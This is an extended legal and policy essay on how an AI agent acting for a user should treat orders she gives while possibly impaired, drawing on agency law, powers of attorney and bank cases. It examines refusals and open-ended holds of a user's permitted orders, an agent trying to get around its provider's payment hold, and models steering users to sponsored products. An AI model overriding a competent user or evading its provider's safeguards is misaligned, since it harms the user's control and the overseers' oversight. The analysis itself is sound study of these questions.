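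| Unresponsive | Contact has broken off for a sustained period | Stop advising her and follow her earlier wishes under the authority of a designated fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act for her |
| Permanently incapacitated | A designated evaluator has formally found permanent incapacity | Act under a durable power of attorney or similar legal instrument, guided by her earlier wishes |

The same test applies to everyone in a chain of delegation. If Maya asks her brother to manage her bills and he uses an AI agent to do it, both his condition and hers matter. A person's condition can also change for the better, as when a child grows up and takes over an agent that a parent set up.

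The draft requires that people be able to say in advance what should happen in each state they might be in. The system must keep these instructions and consult them when it acts, and an order given in a compromised state cannot override them.

Second, the system must treat the person's state as changeable and infer it from what it can observe, such as her presence, her responses or silence, and how her behaviour compares with her usual pattern. It may not assume that she is still in the state it last recorded.

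Finally, each state needs its own rules for who can authorize what, and the system has to record every change of state. The record should include what triggered the change, when it happened, which rules took effect and what the agent did under them. Maya could use the record the next morning to find out why her transfer had not gone through.

Bucci and colleagues expect that CAEP and SSF could carry reports of a person's state between companies, but there is no standard source for those reports. They say working implementations have derived a person's state from behaviour in real time, and they mention a demonstration in April 2026, but they give no error rates. NHTSA's experience with a much simpler measurement is a reason to ask for error rates.

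### Maya's order under the draft

Whether the system sends Maya's money at 3 a.m. depends on the state it assigns to her. One of the draft's signs of impairment is reduced responsiveness, which fits a person who is sedated or slowly losing her memory. Maya answers instantly and has sent fifty messages tonight. The five states run roughly from full participation to none, but mania makes her more active. A system that checks for declining participation could easily class her as normal and send the money. The broader sign, a departure from her expected pattern, might reveal her impairment if the system knows that pattern well.

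Suppose the check classes her as impaired. The AI agent then sets aside both the transfer and the resignation. If she insists after the agent explains this, her insistence counts as another new order and doesn't change the outcome. This is a real improvement on the confirmation prompt.

It is less clear whether the agent may keep paying her rent. While she is impaired, the agent may do only what she authorized for that state, and in the spring she authorized payments in general without thinking about illness. Under a strict reading of that rule, the agent would stop paying her landlord.

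Maya might also tell the agent to stop everything and disconnect from her bank. If this new order also has to wait, she cannot switch off her own agent. Designers could fix this by immediately accepting orders that reduce the agent's powers and delaying only orders that spend money or extend those powers. They would need an exception for anything she had protected in advance, such as a standing order for medicine.

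The waiting period has no fixed end either. The draft keeps new orders waiting until the person recovers, and a manic episode can last for weeks. A delay that long is closer to suspending her control over her own money than to holding an order until noon.

The draft would give mixed results on the other nights. When Maya is under threat or believes a lie, she is coherent and reachable, so the agent would probably obey. It might also obey when she is in crisis and calmly settling her affairs, in which case nobody would contact her. If she works nights, 3 a.m. is normal for her, but she has never given away $20,000 before, and the system might wrongly count that as a sign of impairment.

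### Who decides that she is impaired

Bucci and colleagues call for "an authoritative evaluation mechanism" but don't say who should run it or where its authority would come from. Nobody who might do so is well placed to judge Maya tonight. The company behind the AI agent may be able to read her messages, but it has no clinical training and may prefer whichever answer reduces its liability. Her bank can see only the payment, and her psychiatrist is asleep.

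The law generally presumes that an adult has the capacity to make decisions until someone shows otherwise. A system that treats unusual behaviour as impairment comes close to reversing that presumption, because people also behave unusually when they fall in love, join a church or inherit money. An error would be hard to undo, because once the system has classed Maya as impaired, it may treat even her objection as a new order that has to wait, and the draft describes no way to contest the result.

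Supporters of the draft can answer that a standard is useful even before anyone settles who should judge a person's condition. CAEP defines how to report that a device has fallen out of compliance without specifying which company should inspect it. A common format for reporting a person's condition would likewise leave courts, clinicians and users free to decide whose reports count. Bucci and colleagues also connect their proposed states to powers of attorney and guardianship, for which the law already has procedures.

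That answer works well for lasting findings, but less well at 3 a.m., when software has to act before any qualified person can look. The soft paternalist's answer to the man on the bridge suggests that software could briefly delay one order while someone finds out whether the choice is really Maya's. A person with the proper authority would have to decide on any longer restriction.

The draft requires a formal human assessment only for permanent incapacity. When a user becomes unresponsive, authority passes to the fiduciary based on the system's evaluation and the user's earlier wishes, without a human decision at the time. A woman who lost her phone on a long walking holiday could come home to find her sister in charge of her accounts. She would have chosen her sister, and perhaps the conditions for the transfer, but she would reasonably want someone to have tried to reach her through her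 hotel first.

### When refusal does the harm

Suppose Maya is well and is leaving a violent partner. At 3 a.m. she moves her savings to an account he cannot see, and she resigns because he waits for her outside her office. These actions resemble mania to a system that checks for departures from routine. Refusing the transfer could leave her unable to get away.

Under the draft, a system should deny an action unless it can establish that the action is authorized. A companion draft, Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, applies this rule even during network outages. The rule makes good sense against an intruder, because the real owner can log in again and the intruder cannot. But logging in again doesn't help the owner when her own condition is in doubt.

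Both drafts address the harm that refusal can cause. Bucci and colleagues accept that a system should sometimes continue when it cannot complete a check, for instance to give emergency access or when denial would do more harm than continuing, as long as its designers plan and justify the exception. Bucci and Lu want the conditions for refusing defined in advance. A designer could therefore allow calls for help and payments for food, medicine, transport and rent whatever the person's condition.

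Such exceptions would answer much of the objection. They would not help Maya leave her partner, because a sudden transfer of all her savings is the kind of order the safeguard is meant to stop. A short hold with a quick route to a human reviewer would harm her much less than an open-ended wait, but even a few hours could matter.

### One label for many decisions

An ignition interlock stops a drunk person from driving but doesn't restrict their other actions. The draft's states instead describe the whole person, although Bucci and colleagues themselves cite research showing that capacity varies with the subject of the decision and can fluctuate. A single label also can't describe someone who is in crisis but still has capacity.

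Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, another companion draft, that a system should require proof that a request is authorized instead of checking who is making it. Their advice is about identity, but it also applies to capacity. The system should check whether Maya can give this order, and a general description of her condition is only part of the evidence for that.

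The label still has some advantages. Companies could agree on five states more easily than on a separate test for every kind of decision. Checking one action at a time can also miss a pattern. If the agent refuses to send $20,000, Maya might send forty payments of $500, each of which would look harmless by itself. The draft also lets people authorize particular actions for each state, so an "impaired" person could have different permissions for groceries than for savings.

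A system could keep these advantages by using what it knows about the person's recent state as evidence while restricting only particular actions. This would also reveal less about her. A bank that receives an instruction to delay Maya's payments above $5,000 until noon learns little about her, since she may just be careful with money. If it receives the word "impaired", it learns something about her health and may keep that record long after she has recovered.

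## Agency law on orders from a principal who has lost capacity

Courts have had to decide what human agents could still do for principals who fell ill and gave bad orders. Suppose that in the spring Maya hired a bookkeeper instead of connecting an AI agent, and authorized him to make payments from her savings and send email in her name. At 3 a.m. he reads her order to send $20,000 to a stranger and email her resignation to her employer.

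No single US statute governs agency. Lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law. Its main rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The Restatement defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control.

### What the spring grant still covers

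Maya's rent is due in the morning. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that she wants him to act that way. The bookkeeper has Maya's instruction from the spring and no reason to think she now wants to lose her flat.

Under section 3.08, when a principal loses the capacity to do something, her agent's authority to do it for her ends, but only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled that she lacks capacity. Maya's episode will pass and no court has considered her case, so the bookkeeper can still pay the landlord even after he realizes that she is manic. The rule also applies to each act separately, unlike the five states that Bucci and colleagues propose.

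The earlier rule was much harsher. The Restatement (Second) of 1958 treated a principal's incapacity like death "during the period of incapacity" (quoted in Mukatis, 1983, *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*). According to *Diminished Client Capacity*, an article on lawyers' ethics, the old rule voided whatever the agent did afterwards, even if neither the agent nor the other party knew about the incapacity. The Restatement's drafters expressly gave no opinion on temporary incapacity from mental disease, which is Maya's situation.

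Courts often upheld such agents' acts anyway. Meiklejohn (1986), in *Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency*, recounts the case of Lionel Campbell, who in 1965, when he was 62 and healthy, gave his son power to do anything Campbell could do himself. Eleven years later a cerebral haemorrhage left Campbell incompetent. The next day his son spent about $155,000 of his father's money on a Treasury bond with a face value of $200,000. These "flower bonds" paid little interest, but after the owner's death his estate could use them at face value to pay federal tax. Campbell died 23 days after the purchase. The government refused to accept the bond at face value, arguing that the father's incapacity had ended the son's power. The court ruled against the government, stressing that the son could not have been certain how long the incapacity would last.

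Nobody can tell at 3 a.m. how long Maya's episode will last either, so the case supports paying her rent. It gives much less support for making her transfer, because Campbell gave no order after his haemorrhage. His son used authority Campbell had granted earlier, in a way Campbell would probably have welcomed when he was well.

Meiklejohn also notes that most of these disputes reached court after the agent had acted, when judges could only decide who would bear the loss. When courts were asked whether an agent should continue to represent an incompetent principal, they said no. In one case, an 87-year-old father had authorized his son to run his business until the final distribution of his estate. After the father became incompetent, a California court barred the son from interfering with the father's property. These decisions date from the 1930s and 1940s, and later law is more favorable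 to agents. Still, a designer has to decide in advance what an AI agent will do, so rulings that upheld completed deals are weaker support for letting the agent continue than they first appear.

### What an order given tonight can add

The transfer is a harder case than the rent. A general permission to make payments is not an instruction to give Maya's savings to a stranger, and no sensible bookkeeper would do that unprompted. His only evidence that she wants this is the message she has just sent.

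Section 2.01 alone would support sending the money, since the test is what Maya wishes and she plainly wishes this. But under section 3.04, an individual has capacity to act as a principal only if, when the agent acts, she would have capacity to do the same thing in person. Acting through the bookkeeper therefore does not make up for any capacity Maya lacks, and her good health in the spring does not establish that she has capacity tonight. The delegation token in South and colleagues' scheme has no equivalent of this rule.

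Sections 3.04 and 3.08 are hard to reconcile when incapacity is temporary. If Maya lacks capacity for this gift, section 3.04 suggests that she cannot make it through an agent. Yet under section 3.08 the bookkeeper's authority continues, because he has no notice of a permanent loss or a court ruling. A sensible solution is to read section 3.08 as preserving what she authorized while well and section 3.04 as blocking what she tries to add while ill. But that distinction is not in the rules themselves. The stranger's lawyer could argue that the spring grant already covered payments of any size to anyone, and that her message merely chose the payee.

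Under Section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead him to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to what he is doing. If Maya were in a coma, for instance, the bookkeeper should not book the skiing holiday she had asked for. But in her mania tonight, Maya insists on giving away her savings, which she would have refused to do in the spring, so the rule protects her only if her assent means the assent she would give when well. That reading has some appeal, but it would let an agent replace a client's words with his own guess about what she really wants. A bookkeeper could easily overrule the night worker who gives $20,000 towards a child's surgery.

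The rules are clearer for some of the other nights. The night worker has capacity, so her order carries full authority. Maya's order in crisis does too, if she still has capacity. If the bookkeeper knows that a man is threatening her, he cannot reasonably believe that she wishes to pay. If he recognizes the stranger's story as a fraud, he has to tell her. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) explains that agents have a duty to disclose important facts to their principals.

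Maya might also order the bookkeeper to stop acting for her altogether. Section 3.10 lets a principal revoke an agent's authority despite any earlier agreement between them, and it does not separately require that the principal have capacity. The rule supports letting her switch off an AI agent at once.

### Obedience and loyalty

Section 8.09 requires the bookkeeper to comply with all lawful instructions and to act only within his actual authority. Giving money to a stranger is lawful, so he disobeys Maya if he refuses while she has capacity, but he may exceed his authority if he pays when she lacks it. He has to judge her capacity from a few dozen messages.

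Section 8.01 requires the bookkeeper to act loyally for Maya's benefit in everything connected with the agency. The rules that follow forbid an agent to take benefits from third parties, represent the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property and secrets for himself. These rules suggest that the duty is meant to prevent conflicts of interest, although someone could read it more broadly as a duty to protect Maya from herself. The bookkeeper doesn't have that kind of conflict here, since he gains nothing from her gift.

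If he were taking a share of the $20,000, his duty of loyalty would clearly forbid it unless Maya had consented. Her consent would excuse him only if he had obtained it in good faith, disclosed the important facts and dealt fairly with her. He could hardly claim to have dealt fairly if he knew that she was manic. The same reasoning would apply to a company that earned a fee whenever its AI agent moved a user's savings.

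The duty of loyalty therefore gives little guidance to a disinterested agent whose principal wants to harm herself, and the duty of obedience favours paying, as it did for Barclays when Mrs Philipp ordered her payments. But section 3.10 allows a human agent to renounce his authority by telling the principal, whatever their agreement provides. The bookkeeper could tell Maya that he will keep paying her bills but that she will have to make this transfer herself.

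### The English cases

English judges have often held that a principal's incapacity ends her agent's actual authority, even if the agent is unaware of it. Much of the case law concerns who should then bear the loss. Higgins's *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions* examines two conflicting Court of Appeal decisions.

In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband had led a shopkeeper to believe that his wife could buy goods on his credit. While he was in a mental home, she ordered boots and shoes and did not pay. After he recovered, the shopkeeper sued him. All three judges found for the shopkeeper, but for different reasons. Brett thought that insanity had ended the wife's authority, but that the husband should bear the loss because his conduct had misled the shopkeeper. Cotton did not decide whether her authority had ended, and held the husband liable until the shopkeeper learned of his condition.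 Bramwell held that insanity short of dementia did not end the wife's authority. On Bramwell's view, Maya's bookkeeper would keep the authority she gave him in the spring.

In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), Toynbee hired solicitors to defend him against a defamation claim and then became insane. The solicitors filed a defence without knowing this, and told the other side when they found out. The court still held that their authority had ended when he became insane, and ordered them to pay the claimant's wasted costs. It applied an older rule that anyone who claims to act for another person implicitly promises that he has authority to do so, even if he does not know that it has ended. One judge agreed only "reluctantly, and not without doubt". The other two did not mention *Drew v Nunn* in their judgments, although counsel had cited it.

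Higgins blames much of the confusion on the word "authority". Whether an agent may act is a matter between him and his principal, but he can lose that authority and still keep what Higgins calls power, the ability to commit the principal to somebody else. If a buyer instructs a friend to bid for a table, then cancels the instructions but forgets to tell the auctioneer, the buyer has to pay when the friend bids anyway.

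The distinction explains Maya's resignation better than it explains her gift. Her employer receives an ordinary email from her account and has no reason to doubt it, so the employer may be entitled to rely on it even if the bookkeeper had no authority to send it. Peter Watts, a co-author of the textbook *Bowstead and Reynolds on Agency*, has written about contracts that agents make for principals whose incapacity is "latent", meaning not apparent to the other side. Maya's mania is latent to her employer but not to the bookkeeper, who has read the messages she sent all night. An AI agent would often be in the bookkeeper's position.

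Higgins proposes that a principal's insanity should remove her agent's power only if the other party knows about it or if she could not have done the act herself. This rule reconciles the two decisions, because an insane person could make a binding contract with a shopkeeper who did not know of her condition but could not conduct a lawsuit without a guardian. Higgins also considers who should bear the final loss. If Maya had ordered a $20,000 boat, she would owe the dealer the price, but if the bookkeeper knew that she was insane, she could recover from him whatever she had lost beyond the boat's value to her. An agent who noticed the warning signs would therefore have a financial reason to pause.

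The more recent *Blankley* litigation shows that an agent's authority can stop without ending the agent's relationship with the principal. The claimant had suffered brain damage during an operation, and her mental capacity fluctuated. While she had capacity, she hired solicitors on a "no win, no fee" basis to sue the hospital trust. She later lost capacity, and the Court of Protection appointed a partner in the firm as her deputy to conduct the case, which settled for £2.6 million. The trust then objected to part of the legal bill, arguing that her incapacity had ended her contract with the solicitors.

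The High Court rejected the argument, holding that losing authority to act did not automatically end the underlying contract, as Mental Health Law Online's *Blankley v Central Manchester* (2014) records. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Recognising the practicalities in Blankley* (2015), the judge also noted that the agreement provided for termination on the client's death, which suggested that the parties did not expect incapacity to have the same effect.

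The Court of Appeal agreed in 2015. According to the Law Gazette's *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2015), the parties must have foreseen another period of incapacity, and when it came, it caused only a short delay until a deputy could give instructions.

A hold on Maya's transfer follows the same pattern. She knew in the spring that her mania might return, and an AI agent could stay connected to her accounts while holding her unusual orders. But the judges were deciding whether a losing defendant had to pay a bill, and the client had not ordered her solicitors to do anything reckless. The client's delay also ended when a court appointed someone with power to decide, and Maya has nobody with that power tonight.

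### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a document that gives an agent authority to act for a principal. An ordinary one ends when the principal loses capacity, which is when she most needs help. Lawmakers responded with durable powers, which continue after she loses capacity, and springing powers, which take effect only then. Meiklejohn reports that by 1986 nearly every US state had a statute allowing powers of this kind. Many people saw the alternative, having a court appoint a guardian, as humiliating, expensive and slow.

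| Power of attorney | When it starts | What happens if Maya loses capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | When she signs, unless it provides otherwise | It ends, with protection for people who act in good faith without knowing |
| Durable | When she signs, unless it provides otherwise | It continues |
| Springing | When the event it names occurs | It begins, if the event is proof of her incapacity |

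Under the Utah Legislature's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024), an agent who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of the principal's incapacity can still bind the principal, even if the power is not durable. Toynbee's solicitors had no such protection. The Utah statute is stricter than section 3.08 of the Restatement in one respect. Under the Restatement, the bookkeeper keeps his authority until he learns of a permanent loss of capacity or a court ruling. Under a non-durable Utah power, he loses his protection as soon as he actually knows that Maya is incapacitated.

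Rules that protect agents who don't know their principal has lost capacity give agents a reason to avoid finding out. A bookkeeper who never reads Maya's messages is legally safer than one who does. An AI agent reads all of them, so its makers would find it harder to plead ignorance, unless they designed it to ignore signs of illness. A law that adapted the Utah rule to software would have to decide whether information in the agent's memory counts as knowledge.

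A durable power of attorney would let Maya's sister pay the rent during a long episode. The sister could make decisions for Maya, unlike a trusted contact, whom others may only alert. This would not by itself stop Maya from giving orders, because she would keep her own authority. She could also try to cancel the power at 3 a.m., but the Utah statute lets the document name one method of revocation and expressly exclude all others. If Maya had required a signed letter, an angry text message would not be enough.

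Springing powers seem to suit Maya better, because her sister would have no authority while Maya was well. But somebody has to establish that Maya has lost capacity before the power takes effect. Greenleaf Trust's *Agents Amending Trusts* (2026) describes a Kentucky case in which a woman's power was to begin when her "treating physician" certified her incapacity in writing. Other doctors examined her and certified it, and a court appointed a guardian. Her agent then set up a trust for her. Her incapacity was hardly in doubt, but the Kentucky Court of Appeals held the trust invalid because her treating physician had never examined her and certified her incapacity.

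Designers could easily repeat this mistake. If Maya's safeguard began only when her own psychiatrist confirmed an episode, it would fail while the psychiatrist was asleep. A safeguard that depended on sleep data from her watch would fail when she took the watch off. She could name several acceptable sources of proof, but each addition would make a false alarm more likely, and a former partner might try to cause one deliberately. A short hold needs less proof than a transfer of control to her sister, so the two should have different triggers.

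### Software as an instrument

None of these rules binds Maya's AI agent, because software is not an agent in law. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the Restatement's comment that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Sending $20,000 through the AI agent is therefore legally closer to using the bank's app than to instructing the bookkeeper. The AI agent has no legal authority that Maya's mania could end. Whether she can recover the gift depends mainly on the law about gifts that people make directly rather than through a legal agent.

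The comment applies only "at present", and Kolt points out that it cites a single article and ignores earlier scholarship on the other side. Some scholars would treat a program like a human agent when people use it like one, and others think this would only complicate the law. A possible compromise is to treat the case for agency law as stronger when software is more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that the doctrine would then fail where people need it most. A principal is generally not liable for what an agent does beyond the agent's authority, so calling software an agent could leave nobody responsible for its most harmful unexpected actions.

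Kolt uses the doctrine, together with the economic theory of delegation, to identify problems such as unequal information, unclear authority and divided loyalty, rather than applying it directly. Economists usually worry that the agent knows more than the principal about the work. Maya's case is more unusual because her AI agent may have better evidence than she does about her own condition.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers can implement by other means. They rely partly on APIs, the defined channels through which one program sends requests to another, to limit an agent's authority. A bank's API can reject a payment regardless of what the AI agent has decided. They also want developers to train models to respect duties of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, which they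 find missing from current computer science. Finally, they want agents to explain their actions so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

The Restatement would help Maya most if a designer took two requirements from it. A passing illness should not interrupt her rent payments (section 3.08), and an old permission should not count as proof that she can make a large new gift tonight (section 3.04). Neither requirement gives the software a way to recognize mania, and an explanation the next morning would help her only if the bank could still recover the money.

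Cheong and colleagues doubt that agency law fits even as a guide to what users should expect. It assumes one principal and one agent. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the product around it, and the user, so the agent cannot give the user undivided loyalty. They cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. They add that liability cannot deter software, which has no money or reputation to lose. The court in *Yonge v Toynbee* could order the solicitors to pay costs, but a court that found fault with Maya's AI agent would have to look for a company to pay.

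Divided loyalty can sometimes help the user. Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent devoted wholly to one person might ignore its provider's safety rules. If the provider held large payments to new payees until noon, such an agent might try to get around the hold because Maya demanded it. Their point about competence is a more serious objection. Under sections 2.01 and 3.09, an agent's authority depends on what the agent should reasonably believe. A court can judge a solicitor or a bookkeeper against the practice of the profession, but there is no settled standard for what a careful AI agent should conclude from fifty excited messages.

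*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) offers a partial answer by placing fiduciary duties on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents instead of on the software, especially in fields such as finance and health. Each company would have to act in the user's best interests within the task she delegated and disclose any conflicts of interest. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would forbid agents to benefit their providers to the user's detriment, was still a discussion draft in August 2026. A duty of this kind could stop a company from encouraging Maya to spend at night to collect fees on her payments. It would give much less guidance to a company that earned nothing from her transfer and had to decide whether to send it.

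## What banks and brokers must do with a customer's harmful order

Maya's AI agent is not an agent in law, but English law treats a bank as its customer's agent when it pays out money on her instructions. The courts have therefore had to decide what such an agent should do when a genuine customer gives a disastrous order.

### The Philipps' savings

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lord Leggatt (2023) describes how a fraudster telephoned Dr Robin Philipp in February 2018. The caller claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, and to be investigating fraud at the firm that held Philipp's investments. Over several calls, Philipp and his wife Fiona came to believe that they had to move their money to "safe accounts".

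On 5 March a police officer visited the couple and warned them that she believed someone was defrauding them, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police. That same day, Dr Philipp had £950,000 moved from his investments to his wife's current account at Barclays. On 10 March Mrs Philipp went to a branch and ordered a transfer of £400,000 to the United Arab Emirates, and three days later she ordered another of £300,000. Before making each payment, Barclays telephoned her, and she confirmed that she had requested it and wished to go ahead.

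A second police visit changed nothing, so on 16 March the police contacted Barclays, which froze the account at once. Three days later Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000. When the branch refused, the couple rang the bank's fraud department and falsely claimed they would lose a contract unless the money went that day. They accepted the truth only after a third police visit, on 26 March. By then they had lost £700,000, most of their life savings.

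The freeze saved the last £250,000 because, unlike the warning and the two confirmation calls, which failed, it did not depend on the couple's agreement. Maya has less help at 3 a.m. than the Philipps had, since they were of sound mind and had a police officer at the door.

### Why Barclays was right to pay

Mrs Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that it should have withheld the payments if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. A High Court judge dismissed her claim without a trial, and the Court of Appeal revived it. In July 2023, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this part of her claim.

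Leggatt begins with the contract, under which a bank must promptly make any payment the customer clearly orders if the account holds enough money. Whether the payment is wise is not the bank's concern. The duty is strict, so acting reasonably is no defence for failing to pay. The main exception is that a bank need not pay if doing so would break the law, but it must be right about that. A New Zealand bank once withheld a payment because it believed that paying would help someone commit a breach of trust. The bank had no defence, however reasonable its belief, because there was no evidence of any such breach.

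Mrs Philipp's lawyers relied on a bank's other duty, to use reasonable care and skill. The leading case was *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, in which a company's chairman had diverted money the company had borrowed to buy chemist's shops. The judge thought the duty to pay promptly could conflict with the duty to take care. He struck a compromise, under which a bank must not carry out an order while it has reasonable grounds to believe the order is an attempt to misappropriate the company's funds. The Court of Appeal thought a similar compromise might protect deceived customers like Mrs Philipp, and wanted a trial with expert evidence on banking practice.

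Leggatt replied that the two duties cannot conflict. The duty of care governs how a bank carries out an order, and gives it no reason to disobey a clear and valid one. The bank must choose sensibly if a customer leaves the method of transfer open, and it may have to ask what she meant if her instruction is ambiguous.

He kept the rule from *Quincecare* but gave it a different basis. Customers don't authorize their agents to defraud them, so an agent who orders a payment dishonestly has no actual authority to do so. A bank with good reason to be suspicious must therefore check that the customer authorized the order. The same reasoning would presumably apply if an attacker took over Maya's AI agent and used it to send the money. The rule did not help Mrs Philipp, because she had given the orders herself.

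Her lawyers also argued that she had never intended to pay criminals, since she thought the accounts were safe. Leggatt called this argument "not a good one". An intention that rests on a false belief is still real, even if someone else's lie produced the belief. She may be entitled to recover the money from the fraudster because of the lie, but her order to the bank still stands. Similarly, a designer may have good grounds for holding Maya's transfer, but cannot justify the hold by claiming that she doesn't really want to send the money, because tonight she does.

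A contract can change the default. Barclays' terms allowed it to refuse a payment that it reasonably thought was connected to fraud, which protected the bank when it blocked Mrs Philipp's third transfer. Without that term, she might have been able to sue if the refusal had cost her money. But the term did not require Barclays to refuse suspicious payments, so it gave her no claim over the first two. The company behind an AI agent could reserve a similar right to pause unusual orders. In Britain, it would have to word the term carefully, because an unfair term does not bind a consumer.

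The court let Mrs Philipp continue with one part of her claim, that Barclays should have tried to recall the money sooner. She told the bank about the fraud on 27 March, but it did not try until 31 May. Before she reported the fraud, the bank had no authority to reverse payments that she still wanted. For Maya, this means the stranger could spend the money long before she was well enough to ask for it back.

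### Doubts about capacity

One paragraph of the judgment is much closer to Maya's case. Leggatt writes that if a bank has reasonable grounds to believe a customer lacks the mental capacity to operate an account or manage her financial affairs, its duty of care may require it to wait until it can make further inquiries. A deceived customer's order is still valid, but an order from a customer who lacks capacity may not be.

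Nobody had suggested that Mrs Philipp lacked capacity, so the decision did not depend on this paragraph, and it does not bind later courts. The paragraph also refers to a customer's ability to manage her affairs in general, whereas Maya may lack capacity only to make the gift.

In support, Leggatt cites a Singapore case, *Hsu Ann Mei Amy v Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp Ltd* (Chief Justice Chan, 2011). Madam Hwang, an elderly customer, had more than S$8 million on deposit. In May 2008 her adopted daughter, Amy, brought her to the bank to move all of it into a joint account. An officer noticed that Hwang looked dazed. When he tried to explain what the account would involve, Amy interrupted and forcefully told her mother to sign, which she did. Two days later, bank staff visited Hwang at home. She could not remember going to the bank and said she had no intention of opening a joint account.

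Amy then announced that her mother would close all her accounts. The bank prepared twelve questions for Hwang and persuaded Amy to leave the room while staff asked them. Hwang relaxed once Amy had gone. She did not know where she was and said the woman who had brought her was her niece. She also said she was happy with the bank and had no need to close her accounts. Amy came back before staff had finished and took her away. The bank carried out neither instruction, and Hwang sued for damages.

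Five medical professionals gave evidence about Hwang's mental capacity over nearly five days of the trial. The Court of Appeal called this "a complete waste of the court's time", because the case depended on whether the circumstances had put the bank on notice that something might be wrong, and whether it had then taken reasonable steps. The bank's officers were not competent to assess Hwang's capacity, but they could recognize warning signs and look into them. They had visited her, spoken to her alone and offered another meeting.

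The judges upheld the bank's refusal even though they thought Hwang had probably been competent all along. Her doctors had found dementia and poor short-term memory, but the court-appointed psychiatrist thought she could still manage her finances in 2008, except perhaps during less lucid episodes. The judges suspected that the real problem was pressure from Amy, although the bank's lawyer had not argued this.

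A bank can therefore be wrong about a customer's capacity and still be right to wait. This seems to contradict the New Zealand case, where a reasonable mistake was no defence. The best explanation is that the Singapore bank had reason to doubt whether it had received a valid order at all, while the New Zealand bank had a valid order and chose not to obey it. Chan does not give this explanation, however. The Singapore judgment treats the duty to obey as subject to the duty of care and cites *Quincecare*, reasoning that Leggatt later rejected. The court decided only that the bank was allowed to refuse. Leggatt goes further, suggesting that a bank may be required to hold back, but neither case tested that.

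The refusal may have done serious harm. In October 2008 a letter in Hwang's handwriting complained that the bank was protecting her from a harm that did not exist, and asked how much longer she would have to endure its delays. In April 2009 the bank paid her S$8.8 million into court, where she could have applied for it. She died in May 2010, before the trial judge ruled. Her will, made and amended in 2008, left everything to Amy, so she may well have wanted her daughter to have the money. The appeal judges thought in hindsight that the dispute might have ended amicably if the lawyers had suggested that the trial judge speak to Hwang alone.

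Maya's bank would have much less evidence than Hwang's. Chan lists warning signs from official guidance on elderly customers, including a sudden large transfer with no apparent benefit to the customer, and uncharacteristic account activity. Both signs fit Maya's gift to the stranger, but they also fit the night worker's gift. Maya's fifty excited messages would be much stronger evidence, but a bank would have them only if it ran the AI agent itself.

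### When the agent knows more than the customer

In the 1978 Australian case *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales*, Justice McGarvie suggested another limit on obedience. A carrier told to leave goods on a factory's loading platform would be foolish to obey if he arrived to find the factory on fire. So would a security officer told to deliver wages to a paymaster who has said he plans to steal them. Their employers left out these exceptions because they were too obvious to mention.

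McGarvie turned this into a test for banks. A bank should not carry out an order when a reasonable banker would know that the customers would not want it to "if they were aware of the circumstances known to the bank".

Leggatt did not decide whether this test is correct, but pointed out that it applies only if the bank knows something the customer does not. Barclays knew that the payments were very large and going abroad to companies Mrs Philipp had never dealt with, but she knew this too and insisted on paying. A bank with reliable information from the police, however, might have to pass it on and check that the customer still wished to proceed.

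The test works well when the stranger has lied to Maya. If her AI agent finds that the account belongs to a known fraudster, it has a fact that she lacks and would want. The Philipps' case shows that she may not believe it at first.

The test works less well when Maya is manic. She already knows how much she is sending and that the payee is a stranger. The agent may have noticed that she is manic when she has not, but learning this might not change her mind. The test could be read as asking what she would want if she were well, but then the agent would have to guess, as it would under the same reading of section 3.09 of the Restatement. McGarvie's carrier only has to know about the fire, not decide which of the factory owner's wishes are authentic.

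### Payment delays and refunds in Britain

The Supreme Court left it to regulators and Parliament to decide who should bear the losses from this kind of fraud. The Consumers' Association had complained to the payments regulator in 2016 that customers had too little protection. It argued that banks could do more to prevent the fraud, and would if they had to refund the victims. A voluntary refund code followed in 2019, but only ten payment providers had joined by the time of the judgment.

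Two weeks before that judgment, Parliament passed a law requiring the regulator to set up a compulsory refund scheme. As Leggatt describes it, the sending and receiving banks each pay half of the refund. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses for payments made through Faster Payments, a British system for transfers between accounts. It would not have covered the Philipps' transfers to the Emirates.

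Refunds became compulsory on 7 October 2024, and later that month banks gained more time to investigate suspicious payments. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank may now delay such a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, three business days later than the usual deadline. The power applies only to sterling payments within the United Kingdom.

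To use it, the bank must have reasonable grounds, beyond speculation, to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. The Financial Conduct Authority warns that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, since many customers have good reasons for erratic spending. Such a payment justifies further inquiry, after which the bank must judge whether it has real grounds for suspicion.

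The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer, the police or others who can help it decide whether to pay. It must make the payment as soon as it establishes that it should, even if the four days aren't over. It must also tell the payer about the delay by the end of the next business day, explain the reason and say what it needs from her. There are exceptions, such as when the bank comes to suspect that she is part of the fraud. The regulator thinks that the notice should normally explain the grounds for suspicion, and that the bank will probably need staff available to answer her questions.

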